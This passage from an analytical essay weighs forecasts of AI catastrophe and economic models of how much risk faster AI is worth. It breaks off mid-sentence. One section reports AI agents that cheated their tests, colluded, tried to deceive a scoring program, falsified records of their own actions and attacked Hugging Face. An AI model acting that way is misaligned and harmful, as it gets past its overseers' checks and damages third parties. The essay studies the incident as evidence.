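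Two other estimates are about AI taking over, whether or not it kills anyone. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, published one in 2022. The other, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), covers a period of about 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming the top human experts at nearly all mental work. The project offers its figure "for the sake of example", as what outside risk assessors might conclude if nobody slowed this process. But its members are pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under its much slower international plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

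| Who made the estimate, and when | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% |
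| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 (illustration) | Irreversible AI takeover during development at full speed | 75% |

Averaging these figures does not make sense, because they estimate the probability of different events. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count toward the panel's estimate but would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count toward Samotsvety's estimate but not the tournament's.

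Some of the estimates also apply only under certain conditions. Suppose that someone accepts the 75 percent for development at full speed, thinks there is one chance in four that this will happen, and puts the danger at 8 percent otherwise. That person's overall estimate is

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.08 ≈ 0.25,

or the same as Samotsvety's. The two figures look like a fierce disagreement, but one person could hold both. Their average, 50 percent, would not be the probability of anything.

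Some estimates of catastrophic AI risk include disasters far smaller than human extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a catastrophic outcome as one that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. Cybercrime victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, about a fifth of that financial threshold, so AI could cause such a catastrophe without threatening humanity's survival.

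### The attack on Hugging Face

The panel answered a month before the clearest real example of AI agents escaping their developer's control. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. On 8 July 2026 it started tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software.

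*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. The three spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the exercises, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject a code obtained that way. They organized research projects to deceive the program, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. Some risked failing their own exercise in order to gather information for the group.

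On 11 July about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined although they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, but at least one called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents needed none of this to pass, because OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to defeat, and the codes they had in the first few hours would have earned a passing score.

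The agents broke into another company's computers, and in a later incident agents also compromised OpenAI's systems. There are no reports that anyone was hurt. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended at once.

The incident is strong evidence for the early steps towards loss of control, because agents pursued a high score by means their developer had not intended, cooperated without permission and tried to hide what they were doing. It is much weaker evidence for the last steps, because the agents apparently wanted to pass a test rather than to gain power or survive, and they misunderstood the test. That is only partly reassuring, since an AI can endanger people without hating them, and these agents attacked a company to get a high score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root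 cause investigations* lists what METR thinks these investigations should establish, including whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training caused the behaviour.

The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, so some details may be wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator personally considers the attack a major warning, and possibly the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

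How much the attack should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected before it. Suppose someone had put the chance of an eventual loss of control at 10 percent, and thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent. Someone who also started at 10 percent, but thinks clumsy cheating of this kind was bound to happen even on the way to safe AI, should stay at 10 percent.

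There is also evidence that developers can improve their models' behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though advising someone differs from facing temptation oneself. When the researchers instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but results in separate audits did not. In a December update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey said that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly". Developers can evidently teach good behaviour that carries over to new situations, but not yet reliably.

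### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have a poor record on AI's abilities, mostly because they expected too little. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by about 2050. Two years later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to May 2026.

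Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

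The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. On average, superforecasters gave the AI advances that later happened a 9.7 percent chance, and experts gave them 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This comparison exaggerates the forecasters' error because it leaves out the advances that did not happen. If a perfect forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 percent chance, about ten will happen, and counting only those ten would make the forecaster look wrong. Still, the superforecasters' lower average counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that if anyone's estimates of existential risk deserve weight, it is the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'.

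People who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, but one does not imply the other, because a catastrophe requires more than a capable AI. The AI must also pursue a harmful goal or serve someone who has one, and people must fail to stop it. An AI's score on a mathematics test is not evidence about either of these conditions.

The panel put the danger at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly, which gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. Someone who accepts both estimates and sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress should put the overall danger at 3.6 percent. If they later decide that rapid progress is 80 percent likely, their estimate should more than double, to 8.4 percent. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, it would only reach 10 percent, so anyone who thinks the danger is 75 percent must also disagree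 with the panel about alignment or about how well people would respond.

### Whether such estimates can justify a law

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities or its economic effects, and Narayanan co-authored the 2025 paper on the expert panel. But they oppose limiting people's freedom because of an estimate that nobody can justify. They argue that a government in a liberal democracy should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that would have to stop releasing its models openly is entitled to ask what evidence supports the 10 percent estimate.

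They know of only three possible bases for an estimate. One is past experience, which motor insurers rely on, but no past event resembles extinction from AI closely enough. Another is theory, which lets astronomers estimate the chance of an asteroid impact that would end a civilization. They have never observed one, but they can draw on thousands of smaller impacts and the physics of large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and in the tournament a relatively high estimate from the AI experts was at least a hundred times a relatively low one from the superforecasters.

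Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is not a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, because success at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and exaggerating rare dangers hardly affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

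The second of these points is weaker than it looks. The difference nearly vanishes because the calculation mixes unlikely events with ordinary ones and has the two forecasters predict different events. An examiner could look at the unlikely events alone. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because the chance of that result would otherwise be

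0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

Researchers can therefore detect exaggeration with a few hundred suitable questions. The first point is much harder to settle, because a forecaster who passed this test on storms and bank failures might still be very bad at forecasting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

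The law professor Matthew Tokson rejects that burden in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that if governments could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, a large share of existing law would be invalid. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with only rough estimates of the risks. For catastrophic dangers he recommends maximin, which means planning for the worst case. He cites Grace's survey as showing that a majority of experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. The share ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, so it was a majority for at most some of the wordings.

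Tokson also argues that extinction from AI has some precedent. He divides it into three parts: people build AI more capable than themselves, the AI is misaligned, and a less capable species dies out. AI already outperforms people in many fields. Developers have seen systems pursue the wrong goal, including one that deleted data it was supposed to sort quickly. Humans and invasive animals have driven many other species to extinction. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the three.

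This method makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't make the answer precise. Someone who gives the three parts chances of 80, 30 and 20 percent gets about 5 percent. Chances of 95, 60 and 50 percent give about 29 percent, and chances of 50, 10 and 5 percent give 0.25 percent. A reasonable person could defend any of these estimates, yet the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. Tokson's precedents are a good reason to think the danger is not negligible, but not a good reason to prefer an estimate of 10 percent to one of 1 percent.

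A legislature may not need to settle that. Suppose a testing rule costs $5 billion a year and removes a tenth of the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1,000 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 1 in 20,000, which is about the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 spread evenly over the years. Nearly everyone in the table could therefore support it. If the rule cost a hundred times as much for the same benefit, the yearly risk would have to be above 1 in 200, or nearly one in three by 2100, and most of the estimates would be too low to justify it. Rough estimates are good enough to justify cheap precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across the whole range of estimates. Their argument is stronger against expensive restrictions, because whether those are worth the cost depends on which estimate is used.

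But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay reasonably asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Estimates too unreliable to support a restriction are also too unreliable to show that AI is safe without one.

The low estimates are also hard to use as a reason for leaving AI alone, because a legislature needs to know how likely catastrophe is if it does nothing, whereas forecasters usually predict what will happen after everyone has responded. On the 2026 panel, some members doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity partly because they expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protective rules first.

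## How much existential risk faster growth is worth

People who agree on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe can still disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk. In his model, Bostrom weighs the risk against extra years of life. Economists also count higher living standards, and they usually model the choice as that of a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants the best result for everyone. In some of their models the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and in others only a chance below one in three hundred.

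### When to switch AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption (yearly spending on goods and services) at a rate *g* while it runs, but each year also has a chance *d* of killing everyone. A planner chooses the number of years, *T*, to run it. To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−*dT*), and the survivors consume e^(*gT*) times as much as today in every later year.

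Running the AI for another year raises the survivors' consumption by *g*, but it adds a chance *d* that they lose everything. To put both in the same units, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. If that value is *v*, the extra year gains *g* and costs *d* × *v*, so the planner should switch the AI off when

*v* = *g*/*d*.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying.

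Suppose *g* is 10 percent and *d* is 1 percent. Then *g*/*d* is 10, and the planner runs the AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When risk aversion is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. A person would then be indifferent about taking a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption for life. When risk aversion is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the person would risk losing no more than a third of their consumption for an even chance of doubling it.

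If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, log utility gives

*v* = 6 + ln *c*,

which reaches 10 when *c* is e^4, or about 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. With risk aversion of 2,

*v* = 7*c* − 1,

which reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent. With risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

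If *d* is 2 percent instead, *g*/*d* is 5. Since *v* is already 6, the planner shuts the AI off at once in all three cases. With 10 percent growth, this happens whenever the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent. Under log utility, a change in *d* much smaller than the disagreements among forecasters can therefore reduce the time the planner runs the AI from forty years to none. Jones calls his own values for *d* "completely made up" and uses them only to explore how the answer changes.

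### Why longer lives count for more than riches

With risk aversion of 2, well-being in Jones's units is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. People are at 6 today and could never get above 7, so even infinite consumption would make them only a sixth better off. To get infinite consumption rather than stay at today's level for ever, a planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With log utility, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to trust log utility when the possible gains are enormous.

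His fuller model also lets AI reduce deaths from disease and ageing. The planner now decides once whether to adopt AI or do without it for ever. Adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. If people survive, consumption either grows at 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner gives each future year 1 percent less weight than the one before, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

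| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. It is half of one in seven because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway. Halving the death rate matters far more. The planner's discounting and the 1 percent death rate together reduce the weight of each later year by 2 percent, so a steady level of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its yearly amount. If AI halves the death rate, this becomes 1/0.015, or about 67. The planner would accept a risk of

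1 − 50/66.7 ≈ 0.25

for the longer lives alone, even if nobody became any richer. A second century of life does not lose its value in the way that a second car does.

Halving the death rate is a strong assumption, because in the model it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But even if AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the cutoff with 10 percent growth and risk aversion of 2 would be 9.7 percent, about twice what it is without any medical gains. *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's later work, also suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on economic growth. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on whether frontier AI would save lives than on whether it would make people rich.

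### What a short delay would have to achieve

Jones's cutoffs compare adopting AI with never having it, whereas advocates of pacing propose delaying it. He says it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it no longer can. We can use the fuller model to calculate how much a wait must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that risk aversion is 2, AI would bring 10 percent growth, the risk of extinction is 5 percent today, and the economy would grow at its ordinary 2 percent during a two-year wait. With no medical gains, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 4.8 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait has to lower the risk to 3.9 percent.

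A planner who would accept a 29 percent risk to avoid losing AI forever should therefore wait two years if that removes just over one percentage point of risk. That planner should not wait nine years, even to remove the whole 5 percent, because too many people would die in the meantime. So the large cutoffs in Jones's table are an argument against a permanent ban or a very long delay, but hardly against the one or two years that Amodei wants.

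### If growth is slower than Jones assumed

Growth of 10 percent a year would be about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Electricity, computers and the internet did not raise that average. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attribute this to "weak links", tasks that limit production because machines cannot yet do them. If AI made software free, for example, builders would still need land and planning permission. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their model suggests AI will raise output by only 4 percent by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

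*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers, but predicts that automation will come sooner and raise growth to at least 30 percent. This difference changes the cutoff fairly little. With risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, the cutoff in Jones's fuller model is 5.3 percent if AI brings 13 percent growth and 6.3 percent if it brings 30 percent. If AI only doubles growth to 4 percent, the cutoff falls to 2.5 percent.

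Weak links may hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers, because a factory needs nearly all its machines to work and a saboteur needs to break only one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that damage to a single link can do great harm, so someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If he is right, people will face serious danger before they enjoy most of the growth, which is a reason to accept less risk in the early years.

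### A model with a cutoff of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They think growth could explode only if AI also took over the major decisions, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down. Their planner can either keep humans in charge, with growth of 1.75 percent a year and no danger from AI, or let AI take over. If AI takes over, people either get growth of 30 percent a year forever or die immediately because the AI is misaligned.

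With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. This threshold rises to 45 percent with log utility and falls to about 1 in 87,000 with risk aversion of 2. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out aligned but resists correction when its goals turn out to be wrong, and so kills everyone after 50 years. If there is also a tiny risk of immediate extinction, the planner accepts up to a 1.2 percent chance that the AI is of this kind. If the danger keeps growing along with consumption, the planner never lets AI take over.

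The 0.28 percent cutoff depends heavily on how well off Growiec and Prettner assume people already are. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth no more than death, so a person who spends $47,000 a year would still want to live on slightly more than one dollar a year. With risk aversion of 1.5, that person already has 99.5 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so AI could add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones's figure is 6. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, people today have only 75 percent of the greatest possible well-being, and the cutoff rises to about 16 percent.

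Jones's figure is better supported, because it comes from the amounts that governments use to value lives. People would probably not give up centuries of consumption for one more year, so the low cutoff is weak evidence that society should refuse a risk of, say, 1 percent. But Growiec and Prettner leave out misuse by people, which would add to the danger, and they choose a growth rate that favours AI.

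They also assume that every misaligned AI would kill everyone. If only one misaligned system in five did, a 0.28 percent limit on extinction risk would allow a 1.4 percent chance of misalignment. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects more generally that economists such as Jones assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. They use log utility, because with higher risk aversion the planner would give up nearly all consumption. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever. Even after that sacrifice, consumption would return to today's level in seven years if the economy grew at 30 percent a year. On the same assumptions, the planner would wait about eight years for AI if the wait removed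 the danger.

Even for much smaller risks, the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and cite an estimate that it spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. They are very probably right that the world spends too little. But their figures are the most that people should pay for guaranteed safety, which no laboratory can provide, and deciding how much to spend on research that might fail requires a different calculation.

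### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) makes that calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response. He doesn't think 4 percent was necessarily the right amount, but it suggests people will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of death. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person.

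In his central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Research can remove at most half of this risk, and every additional year's worth of GDP spent on research halves the part that is still removable. After spending *x* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in percent is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*x*.

The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the ten years. This spending totals 1.58 years' worth of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones counts only people already alive. If the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

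Nobody knows how effective safety research would be on that scale, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The initial risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, and research could remove anywhere from none to all of it. Optimal spending on the research averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was very small or research achieved little. In the central case, for instance, the planner would spend nothing if research were only a fifth as effective.

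These results justify spending much more than AI companies and governments do now, but they do not justify the exact shares of GDP. For the United States, 15.8 percent of GDP would be nearly $5 trillion a year, and safety researchers could not use that much money well at short notice. In February 2026 Jones described a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, as easy to justify. That target is more useful because a government could reach it and learn along the way whether the research works.

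Jones takes the development of AI as given, so he does not ask whether to slow it. But his figures suggest that spending reduces risk more when there is more time. If the danger is five years away, the planner spends 16.9 percent of GDP a year and a risk of 0.78 percent remains. If it is twenty years away, the planner spends only 10.2 percent a year, and the remaining risk falls to 0.62 percent because more research gets done in total. The comparison leaves out what people would lose by waiting longer for AI, so it does not show whether a slowdown is worthwhile.

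Spending could largely replace a slowdown if research were very effective. If a year's worth of GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the planner can bring total risk down to 0.57 percent in ten years, and more time for research would help very little. But in the central case, half of the original risk remains however much is spent. If people can reduce that half at all, they will have to do it another way, such as by not building the most dangerous systems.

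Spending on safety may also slow AI, since safety research needs some of the same chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this trade-off. A tax on the chips would probably slow AI too, and Jones asks whether governments should introduce one and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

A social planner would count everyone's losses, but no such planner decides how fast AI develops. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think these people are unusually willing to take risks. Jones has also wondered whether entrepreneurs are not very averse to risk. If they have close to log utility, they could sincerely believe that a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction was worth taking, while most of the people they put in danger would refuse it.

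Private decision-makers also ignore part of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who are deciding when to deploy a general AI. It is safe with probability π, costs *I* to deploy, and does damage *D* to each of them if it fails. A planner would deploy it only when it was worth more than

(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π,

where the 2 is there because both rivals would suffer. If π is 0.9, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the AI has to be worth about 33. A rival who counted only their own loss would settle for about 22, even without any pressure to be first. With that pressure, the rival who is most worried about the other's carelessness has the strongest reason to hurry.

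Investors may also overestimate the benefits. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents divert some of their capacity from useful work, and divert more of it as AI capacity grows. Each investor takes this common risk as given because a single data centre hardly changes it. A planner would account for the combined effect of many data centres, and would therefore expect a smaller gain in useful output from each one.

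Even a planner would have trouble speaking for everyone, because *v* depends on how rich people are. If AI brings 10 percent growth with a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, *g*/*d* is 5. With risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half the average has a *v* of 2.5 and would want to run the AI for 5.4 years, accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction over that time. Someone who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would refuse the AI even if its yearly risk were only 1 percent.

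Jones's figure of 6 is for Americans, and most people in the world are much poorer. A planner for the whole world might therefore accept more risk than one for the United States, though this assumes that AI would raise everyone's consumption by the same percentage. If most of the gains went to shareholders in a few rich countries, a farmer in Malawi would face the same chance of extinction and get almost nothing in return. Supporters of fast development can fairly appeal to the needs of the poor only if they also have a way to share the gains.

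### The weight on future people

In Jones's fuller model, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk if AI only makes people richer. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and the cutoff would fall to zero if the planner did not discount the future at all. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same lower discount rate raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent.

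The 91 percent comes largely from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the additional people. In another example, the number of births each year is fixed and AI doubles the length of life. The planner would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still very high. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival matters more than the total number of years people live would reject that risk.

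Both figures again come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Even under the assumptions that give 91 percent, a planner who faced a 5 percent risk today should wait two years if waiting would lower the risk to 4 percent. If humanity survived, future generations would enjoy the longer lives with or without the delay. Caring about those generations is therefore a reason to want AI's medical benefits eventually, but only a weak reason to hurry.

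Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs also move in both directions. If their planner discounts the future at 0.2 percent a year instead of 3 percent, the acceptable risk rises from 45 to 88 percent with log utility, but falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent with risk aversion of 1.5. At the 3 percent rate, everything more than 196 years from now gets only about 0.28 percent of the total weight the planner gives the future. The planner would therefore accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone in 196 years in exchange for faster growth until then, which few people who care about their descendants would do.

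Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

### Dangers without a known probability

A planner making a single decision on whether to adopt AI can use these cutoffs without knowing the exact risk, because only the average of the possible values matters. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent should treat it as 10 percent. The AI researchers' median of 5 percent is almost the same as Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent for risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, and far below the 29 percent he finds if AI halves the death rate. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below every cutoff in his table.

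But an average requires some idea of how likely each value is, and people have much less basis for that with unidentified risks. Suppose that a planner with a cutoff of 4.9 percent puts the identified dangers at 4 percent. The planner should then adopt AI only if the unidentified ones add less than about 0.9 percentage points. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers would be far too high, while Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent would be low enough, though neither estimate is specifically about AI. A government can use the economic models to work out how small the unidentified risks would have to be, but not to find out whether they are that small.

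## Whether slower development lowers the total risk

A government that finds the risk from frontier AI too high could still increase it by slowing development. The effect depends on whether the danger comes mainly from having powerful AI or from building it, and on how people use the extra time.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard accrues with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, a deployed AI model that might escape control has another chance to do so every month. Step hazard, which economists also call transition risk, comes from each advance to a higher level. Training a stronger model is dangerous partly because nobody can study its behaviour before it exists. Slower development therefore increases exposure to state hazard without adding steps.

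Suppose that developers are climbing from today's AI to superintelligence. State hazard is 0.01 a month on the way, and the steps add 0.2 for the whole climb, however long it takes. (Both figures are made up.) If the climb takes 18 months, the total hazard is 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38, and the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.32,

or 32 percent. If a government stretches the climb to 36 months and nothing else changes, the total hazard rises to 0.56 and the chance of catastrophe to 43 percent. The slowdown has added 18 months of state hazard without removing any step hazard. But if researchers use the slower climb to halve all the hazard, the total is 0.28, and the chance falls to 24 percent. To break even, they would have to remove about a third of it.

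A pause stops step hazard while it lasts. But if development resumes, people still have to take the same steps, and unless they have learned to take them more safely, the pause has only added state hazard.

It is often hard to tell which kind of hazard a danger is. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing their abilities, which is part of building stronger AI. But it was also running tens of thousands of them for days, and each extra day gave them more chances to find a way out.

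### Why faster growth might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their simplest model contains only state hazard. Each level of technology *A* has its own hazard rate δ(*A*), and people advance through the levels at a speed *v*(*A*). The total hazard is

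∫ δ(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*,

which multiplies the hazard rate at each level by the time people spend there, and adds up the results. Advancing twice as fast halves the time at every level, so it halves the total.

Halting development is the worst policy in this model. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years is 37 percent, and for 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

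Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model adds wealth. In this model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption to make it safer. A poor society gives up nothing, because it needs every dollar and has less to lose. Like Jones's planner, people become more cautious as they get richer. Eventually they start paying for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, but this result requires risk aversion above 1. With log utility, where risk aversion is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

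One simulation uses risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. That rate rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. A one-time jump of ten years' technological progress would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A permanent change in the speed of progress would have a far larger effect. The model implies a chance of survival of at least 81 percent if technology grew twice as fast forever, and at most 42 percent if it grew half as fast.

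So the model is a strong argument against slowing technology permanently but a weak one against slowing it briefly. If all technological progress stopped for two years today, the chance of survival would fall by about 0.13 percentage points, almost the same as Ord's estimates imply for a two-year delay. A slowdown that cut the risk from AI by even one percentage point would easily make up for that.

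In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They argue that growth can make people safer by speeding up technological solutions and by making people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. Below the safest growth rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so there is no trade-off between the two.

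### Slowing one technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write about technology as a whole, whereas pacing would slow only frontier AI. They warn that their simplest result need not hold if some technologies speed up and others do not. In one of their examples, safeguards improve with the calendar, whatever happens to the dangerous technology, and the hazard rate after *t* years is

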